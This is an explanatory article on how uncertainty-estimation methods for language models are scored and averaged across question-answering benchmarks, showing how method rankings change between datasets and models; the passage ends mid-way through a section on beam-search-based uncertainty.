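# Averaging uncertainty scores across question-answering benchmarks, and what the mean hides

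## Uncertainty methods, the datasets and how a mean score is computed

Uncertainty estimation for language models gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so developers need a way to tell which answers to doubt. An application can use the score to withhold a doubtful answer, send the question to a stronger model or pass it to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of procedures for computing such scores, called uncertainty methods. They usually test the methods on several question-answering datasets and rank them by their average result.

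A model answers a question, and the uncertainty method assigns the answer a score. Separately, a correctness judge compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The judge may be a string-matching rule, a text-similarity measure, another language model or a person. After several hundred questions, a metric combines the scores and marks into one number for that method, on that dataset, with that model. Each combination of dataset and model is a cell, and methods are ranked by their mean over the cells. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same sequence with one more step. If the judge returns a grade such as 0.6 instead of a verdict, researchers have to choose a cut-off above which the answer counts as right.

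*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a typical comparison of this kind. Wang and Zhang ran 24 methods on four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini), drew 500 questions from each of four datasets, and used GPT-5.1 to judge free-text answers.

### How a method arrives at a score

Take a trivia question: "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" The reference answer is dry ice.

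The cheapest methods use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer *y* to the question *x*, and the simplest score is one minus that product:

$$U(x,y) = 1 - P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

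If the model gives "dry" a probability of 0.90 and then "ice" 0.98, the product is 0.88 and the uncertainty is one minus that, 0.12. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe this baseline as hard to beat when outputs are short. Each further token shrinks the product, so a long answer looks uncertain just because it is long, and some variants correct for this. The bigger practical obstacle is that many commercial services return only text, which is why Wang and Zhang used only "black-box" methods, which need nothing else.

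Sampling-based methods put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness switched on, and measure how much the answers disagree. The best known is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) tested on TriviaQA and CoQA. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, later applied the idea to detecting arbitrary, incorrect answers. Its point is to measure disagreement in meaning and to ignore differences in wording. A second, smaller model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if both do, they go into the same cluster. With *M* samples, a cluster holding a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of them contributes to the entropy

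$$U_{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

If three of five samples mean "dry ice", one means "frost" and one means "liquid nitrogen", the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. The entropy would be 0 if all five samples agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. Five samples allow only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so the score has only seven possible values, and many of the 500 questions will tie. The score also describes the question more than any one answer, because Wang and Zhang draw the five samples at high randomness but take the answer they send to the judge from a separate, nearly deterministic run.

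A third approach is to prompt the model to state its confidence, for example by ending its response with "Confidence: 0.78". Subtracting this number from one gives the uncertainty. More elaborate prompts call for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and some require the probabilities, including one for "None of the above", to add up to one. This approach takes little extra computation, but as Wang and Zhang point out, the number may reflect a learned style of talking more than what the model knows.

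Hybrid methods combine signals. BSDetector, for example, measures how consistent the answer is with the sampled answers, then has the model check its own answer, counting "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. The final confidence is 0.7 times the consistency score plus 0.3 times the self-check score, so a consistency of 0.6 and a "not sure" give 0.57. Wang and Zhang's survey includes two further families of methods. One compares several chains of reasoning, and the other has several copies of a model debate the answer.

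### The four datasets

The dry-ice question comes from *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which contains about 95,000 question–answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Joshi and colleagues meant it as a reading test and supplied about six evidence documents per question. Uncertainty researchers often leave the documents out. Vashurin and colleagues, for instance, show the model five solved examples and then the question alone, so the task tests what the model remembers. The answers are short. Joshi and colleagues examined a sample of 200 and found that about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, mostly names of people, places and things.

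CoQA, by contrast, gives the model a passage to answer from. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) had pairs of crowd workers hold conversations about passages, with about 15 questions per conversation and 127,000 questions in all. In one passage, Jessica is turning 80 and expecting her family. The first question is "Who had a birthday?", and a later one, asked after it has come out that she expects three visitors, is simply "Who?" (Annie, Melanie and Josh). The later question can't be understood without the earlier turns, so the model receives them along with the passage. Answers average 2.7 words, and about a fifth are a plain yes or no. Workers could phrase their answers freely, and a third of the answers do not appear word for word in the passage, even ignoring capitals and punctuation.

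Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) intended the questions in *HotpotQA* to require more than one paragraph to answer. Crowd workers read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote about 113,000 questions that draw on both. In one example, the reader must name the earlier band of the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The reader must first identify him as Andrew Wood and then find his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Most answers are again names, dates or numbers, with some yes-or-no comparisons between two things.

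The text given to the model varies more for this dataset than for the others. In the original "distractor" setting, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones. In the "full wiki" setting, it has to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. A researcher can also give it only the question. Wang and Zhang do not state which option they chose. With a plain step-by-step prompt, their four models answered between 26% and 62% of the questions correctly, which would be surprisingly low for models that had been given the relevant paragraphs.

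*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) tests knowledge that people rarely write down. Its 12,247 questions come with five options each and no passage. One question is where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, with the options waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Four of the options have the same relation to the river in the database used to create the questions, and a crowd worker wrote the fifth, so word association alone does not help a model much. A simple rule can grade the chosen option, and random guessing is right one time in five.

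Some comparisons don't use exactly these four datasets. Wang and Zhang use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out popular falsehoods, as their multiple-choice dataset. Vashurin and colleagues use MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, alongside CoQA, TriviaQA and a set of school mathematics problems.

### From scores and marks to one number

Suppose that a model has answered six questions and that five samples for each have produced these semantic entropies.

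| Answer | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.00 | correct |
| B | 4, 1 | 0.50 | wrong |
| C | 3, 2 | 0.67 | correct |
| D | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | correct |
| E | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | wrong |
| F | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | wrong |

The most common metric is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plainer reading, which Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, also give: it is the probability that the score puts a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the right order. With *W* for the set of wrong answers, *R* for the set of correct ones, and ties counting half,

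$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R}\Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Big)$$

Three wrong and three correct answers make nine pairs. F scores higher than all three correct answers, which gives 3 points. E scores higher than A and C and ties with D, which gives 2.5. B scores higher than A only, which gives 1. The total is 6.5 out of 9, or 0.72, which many papers would print as 72. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten or taking their square roots does not change the result.

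The accuracy-rejection curve is closer to how someone might use the scores. Discard the most uncertain answer, note the accuracy of the rest, discard the next, and so on. The area under the curve is then roughly the average of those accuracies:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \text{acc}_k$$

where acc<sub>k</sub> is the accuracy after *k* rejections. For the six answers the accuracies run 0.50, 0.60, 0.63, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00 (the third is an average over the two ways of breaking the tie between D and E), and their mean is 0.65. Huang and colleagues object that this number depends heavily on the model. If nearly all of a model's answers are good, the area will be large whatever the uncertainty method does.

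The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, corrects for that by placing the area between two reference points, rejection at random and rejection by an oracle that discards all the wrong answers first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, random rejection gives 0.50 and the oracle 0.81, so PRR is 0.48. Random scores get a PRR of 0, perfect scores get 1, and scores worse than random get a negative value. PRR also works with graded marks without a cut-off, which is partly why Vashurin and colleagues adopted it.

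AUROC and PRR can lead to different conclusions. Swapping the marks of A and B makes the answer with the lowest uncertainty wrong, which lowers AUROC from 0.72 to 0.61 but PRR from 0.48 to −0.06. A sample of six exaggerates the effect, but the reason is general. The least uncertain answers remain through every round of rejection and so affect the whole PRR curve, whereas AUROC weights all pairs equally.

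All of these metrics concern order. The other two common ones concern whether a stated probability can be taken at face value, and they need a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Expected calibration error, ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Wang and Zhang use ten) and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

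The Brier score skips the bins and takes the squared distance between each confidence and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with confidence 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors in the Brier score, and one given with confidence 0.6 adds 0.36. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score.

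A well-calibrated method can still be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and a method gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, the method has a perfect ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Wang and Zhang report a milder case. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 1.04 but an AUROC of 68, both on a scale of 100.

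Semantic entropy is not a probability and can exceed 1, so researchers must convert scores from methods like it before computing an ECE. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for this kind of tuning. Because the resulting ECE depends on both the method and the conversion, Wang and Zhang rely mainly on AUROC to compare sampling-based methods.

### The unweighted mean

Write *S*<sub>m,d,k</sub> for the score of method *m* on dataset *d* with model *k*. With *D* datasets and *K* models, the unweighted mean, or macro-average, is

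$$\bar{S}_m = \frac{1}{D\,K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{m,d,k}$$

Wang and Zhang report these AUROC values for semantic entropy on the three datasets with free-text answers:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Dataset mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.02 | 82.43 | 72.80 | 70.83 | 76.77 |
| HotpotQA | 76.13 | 79.94 | 81.61 | 74.94 | 78.16 |
| CoQA | 73.63 | 71.30 | 79.16 | 69.25 | 73.34 |

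The twelve cells add up to 913.04, and dividing by twelve gives 76.09, the average that Wang and Zhang report. Averaging the three dataset means gives the same result because every dataset has all four models. If one model were missing from one dataset, the two methods would give different averages, and the author would need to specify which one the table uses.

Ranking methods by this mean assumes, among other things, that all twelve cells matter equally. A three-point gain in any cell raises the mean by a quarter of a point, regardless of how many wrong answers the cell's score is based on or whether anyone plans to use the model for that kind of question. A company whose assistant answers questions about customers' documents would have good reason to care far more about CoQA than about TriviaQA.

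The mean also gives a one-point difference the same weight on every dataset, so a dataset where methods differ by ten points affects their ranking more than one where they differ by two. The grading of answers has to be comparable across datasets too. Wang and Zhang use a language model to judge answers on their free-text datasets, which is consistent but open to the judge's errors. Vashurin and colleagues average PRR over tasks with different quality measures. They use a text-alignment score for CoQA and TriviaQA but accuracy for MMLU and the mathematics problems, so a PRR of 0.5 has a somewhat different meaning in each case.

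The mean has nevertheless lasted for decent reasons. It fits in one column, and a reader can recompute it from the printed scores in a minute. It also keeps large datasets from outweighing small ones. The test sets behind the four question-answering tasks of Vashurin and colleagues range from 500 questions for CoQA to 17,210 for TriviaQA, and if every question counted equally, TriviaQA and MMLU would together carry about 94% of the weight. Perhaps most important, the formula has no weights that the inventor of a new method could adjust to favour it.

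That protection does not cover the choice of datasets, which is also a form of weighting. Wang and Zhang reasonably report TruthfulQA in a separate table, because many of their methods do not apply to multiple-choice questions. The average for free-text answers therefore gives TruthfulQA a weight of zero and the other three datasets a third each. Semantic entropy does apply to TruthfulQA and scores about 69 there. Including those four cells would lower its mean from 76.1 to 74.4.

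## How the ranking of methods changes between datasets

Averaging over datasets loses little if the methods rank in much the same order on every dataset. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, the order changes considerably. SelfCheckGPT has the best mean of their eleven sampling-based methods and comes first on HotpotQA and CoQA, but it comes sixth on TriviaQA. SPUQ comes first on TriviaQA but tenth on CoQA. Other studies have found steadier rankings, mostly where the methods differed more in quality.

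### Eleven methods on three datasets

Of the 24 methods, 22 apply to free-text answers, and 11 of those are sampling-based. These 11 make the cleanest comparison because Wang and Zhang evaluate them all on the same answers with the same correctness labels, so any difference in AUROC comes from the uncertainty scores alone. On average, about 69.6% of the answers are correct.

The low accuracy on HotpotQA hints that the models answered without its supporting paragraphs, and so does Wang and Zhang's suggestion that AUROC is lower on CoQA because of its longer context. That explanation would be strange if each HotpotQA question had come with ten paragraphs. If the models saw only the questions, HotpotQA here tests recall in two steps, and CoQA is the only one of the three datasets that tests reading.

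Nine of the methods work from five answers to the same wording of the question. Most of them, like semantic entropy, rely on a small inference model to compare texts. SelfCheckGPT takes each sentence of the model's answer and averages the probability that the samples contradict it. The degree-matrix method, Deg, looks only at the samples and averages their agreement over all pairs:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y_i, y_j)$$

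Here *M* is the number of samples and *s* is the probability that one sample implies the other, averaged over both directions. Five samples that all imply one another give a score near 0. EigV and Ecc treat the same probabilities as a network. EigV gives a kind of fractional count of distinct meanings, and Ecc measures how far the samples lie from their common centre. Kernel language entropy (KLE) and SNNE are variants of semantic entropy that avoid its all-or-nothing clusters. SEU and SINdex replace the inference model with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.

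The other two methods, SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, also change the question. Wang and Zhang have four rewritten versions of each question made and collect an answer to each. SPUQ then computes a confidence in the original answer *y*<sub>0</sub>:

$$C_{\text{SPUQ}} = \frac{\sum_i s(y_0,y_i)\,s(x_0,x_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0,x_i)}$$

The similarity *s* now comes from embeddings, and a rewrite *x*<sub>i</sub> counts for more if it is closer to the original question *x*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose four rewrites of the dry-ice question have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 to the original. The first, second and fourth again produce the answer "dry ice", and the third produces "frost", which has a similarity of 0.3 to "dry ice". The confidence is then 2.92 / 3.55, or 0.82. Inverse-Entropy compares the pattern of similarities among the questions with the pattern among their answers.

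Averaging the AUROC values over the four models gives these results, with each method's rank on the dataset in brackets:

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.21 (6) | 80.34 (1) | 76.29 (1) | 78.28 | 2.67 |
| Deg | 78.33 (4) | 79.97 (3) | 76.24 (3) | 78.18 | 3.33 |
| KLE | 78.25 (5) | 79.72 (4) | 76.28 (2) | 78.08 | 3.67 |
| SNNE | 77.89 (7) | 80.07 (2) | 76.20 (4) | 78.05 | 4.33 |
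| EigV | 78.74 (3) | 78.99 (6) | 75.04 (8) | 77.59 | 5.67 |
| SPUQ | 80.35 (1) | 79.56 (5) | 72.83 (10) | 77.58 | 5.33 |
| Ecc | 76.87 (9) | 78.44 (7) | 76.14 (5) | 77.15 | 7.00 |
| SINdex | 77.04 (8) | 78.16 (8) | 76.01 (6) | 77.07 | 7.33 |
| SEU | 76.56 (11) | 77.35 (10) | 75.70 (7) | 76.54 | 9.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.77 (10) | 78.16 (9) | 73.34 (9) | 76.09 | 9.33 |
| Inverse-Entropy | 79.88 (2) | 76.25 (11) | 70.59 (11) | 75.57 | 8.00 |

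(The paper prints a mean of 77.63 for EigV, but its twelve cells average 77.59. The order is the same either way.)

SelfCheckGPT's mean AUROC is 0.7 points higher than SPUQ's, but it scores 2.1 points lower on TriviaQA, 0.8 points higher on the second dataset and 3.5 points higher on conversations about documents. A developer who chose SelfCheckGPT for a trivia application because of its mean would lose about two points of AUROC, and one who chose SPUQ for its TriviaQA score and then used it on conversations about documents would lose 3.5. The most extreme case is Inverse-Entropy, which has the lowest mean of all the methods but the second-highest score on TriviaQA, after SPUQ.

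Average ranks lift Inverse-Entropy from last place to ninth, above semantic entropy and SEU, because ranks don't reflect how far behind it falls on CoQA. They also exaggerate small gaps. The top five methods on CoQA are within 0.15 points of one another, far too close for 500 questions per model to separate, but they still receive ranks from 1 to 5. The top method also depends on the level at which methods are ranked. Ranking them within each of the twelve cells and averaging those ranks puts Deg first with an average rank of 3.83, just ahead of SelfCheckGPT with 4.00.

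### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. With *d*<sub>i</sub> for the difference between a method's two ranks, and *n* methods without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For TriviaQA and CoQA, the squared differences in rank add up to 268, which gives a correlation of −0.22. SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, the two methods that rewrite the question, each move nine places between the datasets and together account for most of the disagreement (162 of the 268). The correlation among the remaining nine methods is 0.42.

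Adding methods has an even larger effect. Wang and Zhang also test four ways of prompting a model for its confidence: a plain request after step-by-step reasoning, TopK (two candidate answers with a confidence each), VPD (candidates whose probabilities add up to one) and Ling (doubt expressed in words, which a fixed table turns into numbers). Each comes in a single-response version and a version that averages over five responses, making eight in all. Ranking these together with the eleven sampling-based methods raises all three correlations:

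| Pair of datasets | Eleven sampling-based methods | Without SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy | Eleven plus eight versions of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and CoQA | −0.22 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA and HotpotQA | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA and CoQA | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The eight additions include some very good and some very poor methods. The averaged versions of VPD, TopK and step-by-step confidence take the top three places on every dataset. The single-response versions of Ling and step-by-step confidence always come last and second-last. These fixed points at the top and bottom pull the correlation up, although the methods in the middle swap places as much as before. (The comparison is slightly less clean because the prompted methods choose their own answers, so the marks differ a little.)

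A single correlation therefore can't show whether rankings carry over from one dataset to another. Any one of the three datasets is enough to decide between a single stated confidence and an averaged one, but no single dataset is enough to decide between SPUQ and SelfCheckGPT.

### The best method also changes with the model

Averaging over four models hides some of the changes in ranking. On TriviaQA, the best of the eleven sampling-based methods is SelfCheckGPT for Qwen3-4B, SPUQ for Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini, and Inverse-Entropy for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some margins are tiny, such as SPUQ's 0.09-point lead over SelfCheckGPT for Qwen3-30B. But Inverse-Entropy leads by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and ranks tenth for Qwen3-4B. Across all twelve model-dataset pairs, seven different methods rank first at least once, and none ranks first more than three times.

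The agreement between datasets depends on the model as well:

| Model | TriviaQA and HotpotQA | TriviaQA and CoQA | HotpotQA and CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.18 | −0.32 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.64 | −0.73 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | −0.31 | 0.02 |

For the smallest model, the methods rank in broadly the same order on all three datasets. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the order is nearly the same on HotpotQA and CoQA but close to reversed on TriviaQA. Part of this difference must be noise, because the stronger models make few mistakes on TriviaQA and CoQA, so each AUROC there depends on a small number of wrong answers.

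On average, method rankings for the same model on two datasets correlate at 0.19, compared with 0.34 for two models on the same dataset. For these methods, changing the dataset therefore changes the ranking somewhat more than changing the model does.

The leading method also changes between datasets in the full free-text comparison: the averaged version of VPD leads on TriviaQA, SteerConf on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA. SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that push the model to be more cautious or bolder, and gives a high score only if both the answer and the confidence stay consistent. DiNCo lowers the confidence in an answer if the model is also confident in rival answers, and combines the result with a measure of consistency.

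SteerConf has the highest mean of all, 82.64, against 82.53 for averaged VPD. Yet VPD beats it on two of the three datasets:

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 83.07 | 85.82 | 78.89 |
| VPD, averaged | 83.98 | 84.15 | 79.47 |

SteerConf's 1.7-point lead on HotpotQA outweighs its two smaller deficits on other datasets. If another trivia dataset had been used instead of HotpotQA, VPD would quite possibly have ranked first.

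### Multiple-choice questions

The ranking changes again on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, Wang and Zhang could run twelve methods, with the four prompting methods again in two versions each. Two methods designed for multiple choice score highest. T3, with an AUROC of 85.8, has the model argue for every option and then rate the options with all the arguments in view. UF, with 85.6, multiplies a measure of certainty about the question by a measure of how firmly the model sticks to an option. Averaged TopK and VPD follow at 84.8 and 84.4. Semantic entropy reaches only 69.2, and COTA, which compares chains of reasoning step by step, scores 50.2, no better than random.

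Fourteen of the sixteen entries also appear in the free-text comparison, and their ranks on TruthfulQA correlate at 0.58 with their ranks by free-text mean. That is fair agreement, but SteerConf, first of the fourteen on free text, is eighth on TruthfulQA. The AUROC values also come from slightly different sets of answers. T3 lowers DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 78% with an ordinary prompt to 66%, so its excellent score for that model comes with worse answers.

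The ranking reverses more sharply in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, an earlier and larger comparison that scores methods by PRR. The benchmark tested text-only methods on GPT-4o-mini and on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. On CoQA and TriviaQA, measuring disagreement among samples clearly beat asking the model how confident it was. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, asking the model worked better, most consistently for GPT-4o-mini.

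Three sampling-based methods, EigV, Deg and Ecc, still ranked highest on the average over all the question-answering tasks. Anyone who used that average to choose a method for multiple-choice questions would have picked a sampling-based one, although another family of methods did better on those questions.

The same benchmark also tested methods that use token probabilities, on the base versions of Mistral and Stable LM. The plain probability of the answer ranked first on MMLU for Stable LM and second for Mistral, but it fell well behind the best methods on school mathematics problems. The best method on those problems for Mistral was CCP, which checks whether the model's next-best tokens would have changed the meaning. For Stable LM it was HUQ-MD, a hybrid that also measures how unusual the input is. Sampling-based methods did well on CoQA and TriviaQA but again fell far behind on MMLU.

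### Commonsense questions

TruthfulQA can't substitute for CommonsenseQA, because TruthfulQA questions are designed to draw out popular falsehoods, while CommonsenseQA asks things like where to hold a cup in a river. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same fifteen methods on both TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. Most of these methods need access to the model's token probabilities or internal states. The paper's own method, SIVR, measures how much the model's internal representation of each token varies from layer to layer, and trains a small classifier to recognise the patterns that go with wrong answers.

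The table gives AUROC for six of the fifteen methods on two Llama models, with ranks among all fifteen in brackets:

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama 3B | CommonsenseQA, Llama 3B | TriviaQA, Llama 8B | CommonsenseQA, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIVR | 89.31 (1) | 66.57 (2) | 89.48 (1) | 68.32 (3) |
| TAD | 88.25 (2) | 68.00 (1) | 87.02 (2) | 74.48 (1) |
| SAR | 84.72 (4) | 57.15 (12) | 83.66 (4) | 53.58 (13) |
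| Semantic entropy | 84.44 (5) | 57.47 (10) | 81.65 (7) | 62.46 (6) |
| Energy | 76.50 (11) | 60.82 (6) | 67.50 (12) | 65.27 (4) |
| P(True) | 66.63 (14) | 50.06 (15) | 65.04 (14) | 45.09 (15) |

SIVR ranks first on TriviaQA for both models, and TAD, another trained method, ranks first on CommonsenseQA for both. SAR, which gives more weight to the tokens and sampled answers that matter most for the meaning, drops from fourth place to twelfth or thirteenth. Energy, a score computed from the raw outputs that are converted into token probabilities, rises in the ranking. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, performs poorly throughout.

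The two datasets' rankings of all fifteen methods correlate at 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. Scores vary widely, as they did among the nineteen free-text entries above, with AUROC on TriviaQA ranging from 53 to 89 for the smaller model. The trained methods that lead on one dataset also rank near the top on the other.

Scores fall more between datasets than the ranking changes, so a method can keep its rank and still become nearly useless. Semantic entropy's score drops 27 points from TriviaQA to CommonsenseQA for the smaller model and 19 for the larger one.

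Ranks also mean little on a dataset where no method works. On MMLU with the smaller Llama model, Srey and colleagues report that P(True) ranks first of the fifteen methods, after ranking fourteenth on TriviaQA. But all fifteen MMLU scores lie between 45 and 53, which is about as good as guessing.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) compares three types of uncertainty scores on CommonsenseQA and five other datasets, using 1,000 questions from each. NQ-Open and PopQA require factual answers in free text, so they are the closest to TriviaQA. AI2-ARC is multiple-choice, and GSM8K and SVAMP consist of math problems. The first type of score uses fifteen sampled answers per question, the second uses token probabilities, and the third uses a language model that judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer.

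Their summary of the best score in each family uses F1, which balances how many of the answers accepted as correct really are correct against how many correct answers are accepted. These are the results for Gemini 1.0 Pro:

| Dataset | Best sampling-based | Best token probability | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 (non-contradiction) | 0.80 (lowest token) | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 (semantic entropy) | 0.56 (lowest token) | 0.48 |
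| PopQA | 0.53 (semantic entropy) | 0.46 (lowest token) | 0.42 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 (semantic entropy) | 0.93 (lowest token) | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 (non-contradiction) | 0.51 (average token) | 0.34 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 (semantic entropy) | 0.86 (average token) | 0.60 |

The families of methods rank in the same order on all six datasets, although some of the gaps are only 0.01. The best method within a family changes between datasets. Among token-probability methods, the lowest token probability in the answer works best for multiple-choice and factual questions, while a length-adjusted average works best for mathematics. Measured by AUROC, the lowest-token score does very well on NQ-Open but ranks near the bottom of all the methods on GSM8K.

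The study's two models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, are old, and Bouchard and Chauhan expect that newer models might make better judges. The poor performance of the judge-based methods is therefore the result least likely to still hold.

Because the best score changes between datasets, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* combines the scores in a weighted average and tunes the weights on graded answers from each dataset. In the paper's later version, with four models, such a combination beat the best single score in 18 of 24 AUROC comparisons. Tuning the weights requires graded answers to the kind of question the method will be used on, which a published mean does not provide.

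### Evidence that rankings can be stable

The strongest evidence that rankings are stable comes from outside question answering. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested models that choose where to click, given a screenshot and an instruction. A click is correct if it lands inside the target's box. They ran 27 uncertainty methods on four open-weight models and four datasets, ranked the methods by AUROC for each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and computed the correlation between every pair of rankings.

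All 120 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.705. The highest were between datasets for the same model, reaching 0.969 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B, a model specialised in this task. Correlations between models on the same dataset were often high too, such as 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a choice of method carries over fairly well to a new dataset if the model stays the same.

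The two studies compare very different sets of methods, which could explain why these numbers are so far from the −0.22 for TriviaQA and CoQA. The 27 methods include several that read the model's internal states, and these often score far above the rest. In one cell, the best of them had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the best method that asks the model for its confidence. Wang and Zhang's eleven sampling-based methods lie within six points of one another on each dataset. Small disturbances can reorder methods that are that close together, but would barely change a gap of 24 points.

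A second part of the clicking study supports this reading. Researchers cannot see the internal states of commercial models accessed through an interface, so they could use only eight methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean correlation over the 66 pairs of cells fell to 0.127. Wang and Zhang's results for eleven methods also form twelve cells and 66 pairs, with a mean correlation of 0.19. Two quite different tasks show about the same weak agreement when only text-based methods are available.

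The ranking of methods on an open-weight model had, on average, almost no correlation with their ranking on a commercial one. The mean correlation for the eight shared methods was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.37). Individual correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.88, partly because each ranking included only eight methods.

Kumar and colleagues recommend reusing a choice of method on a new dataset only if the model is unchanged, and otherwise ranking the methods again on labelled examples from the intended use. For closely matched sampling-based methods, reusing the choice looks optimistic even with the same model, because the average correlation between datasets in Wang and Zhang's results was 0.19 for the same model. A developer choosing among these methods would need labelled examples of the new questions whether or not the model had changed.

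## Why different datasets favour different methods

A sampling-based method works well when a model repeats itself on questions it can answer and varies on those it can't. Some datasets fit that assumption better than others. They differ in the form of the answers, whether the model reads a passage first, how many correct answers a question has and how much reasoning it takes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing whole datasets, which differ in several of these ways at once, so it can't show which difference matters. The main exception is an experiment in which researchers rewrote the same questions to have one valid answer, several valid answers or no clear meaning.

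### The form of the answer

Answers to trivia questions are mostly short names, and a model that samples several answers often produces the same string twice. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the model Gemma 3 4B. When the answers were short, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Agreement is easy to detect in such cases, because a name like "Malfunkshun" can be matched exactly. But a few samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model agrees with itself. If a model gives a certain name with probability 0.58, that name's share of five samples has a standard error of 0.22.

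Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and ends with *M* different candidates *b*<sub>i</sub>. The uncertainty of the answer *y* is then its average dissimilarity to the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big(1 - s(b_i, y)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(b_j \mid x)}$$

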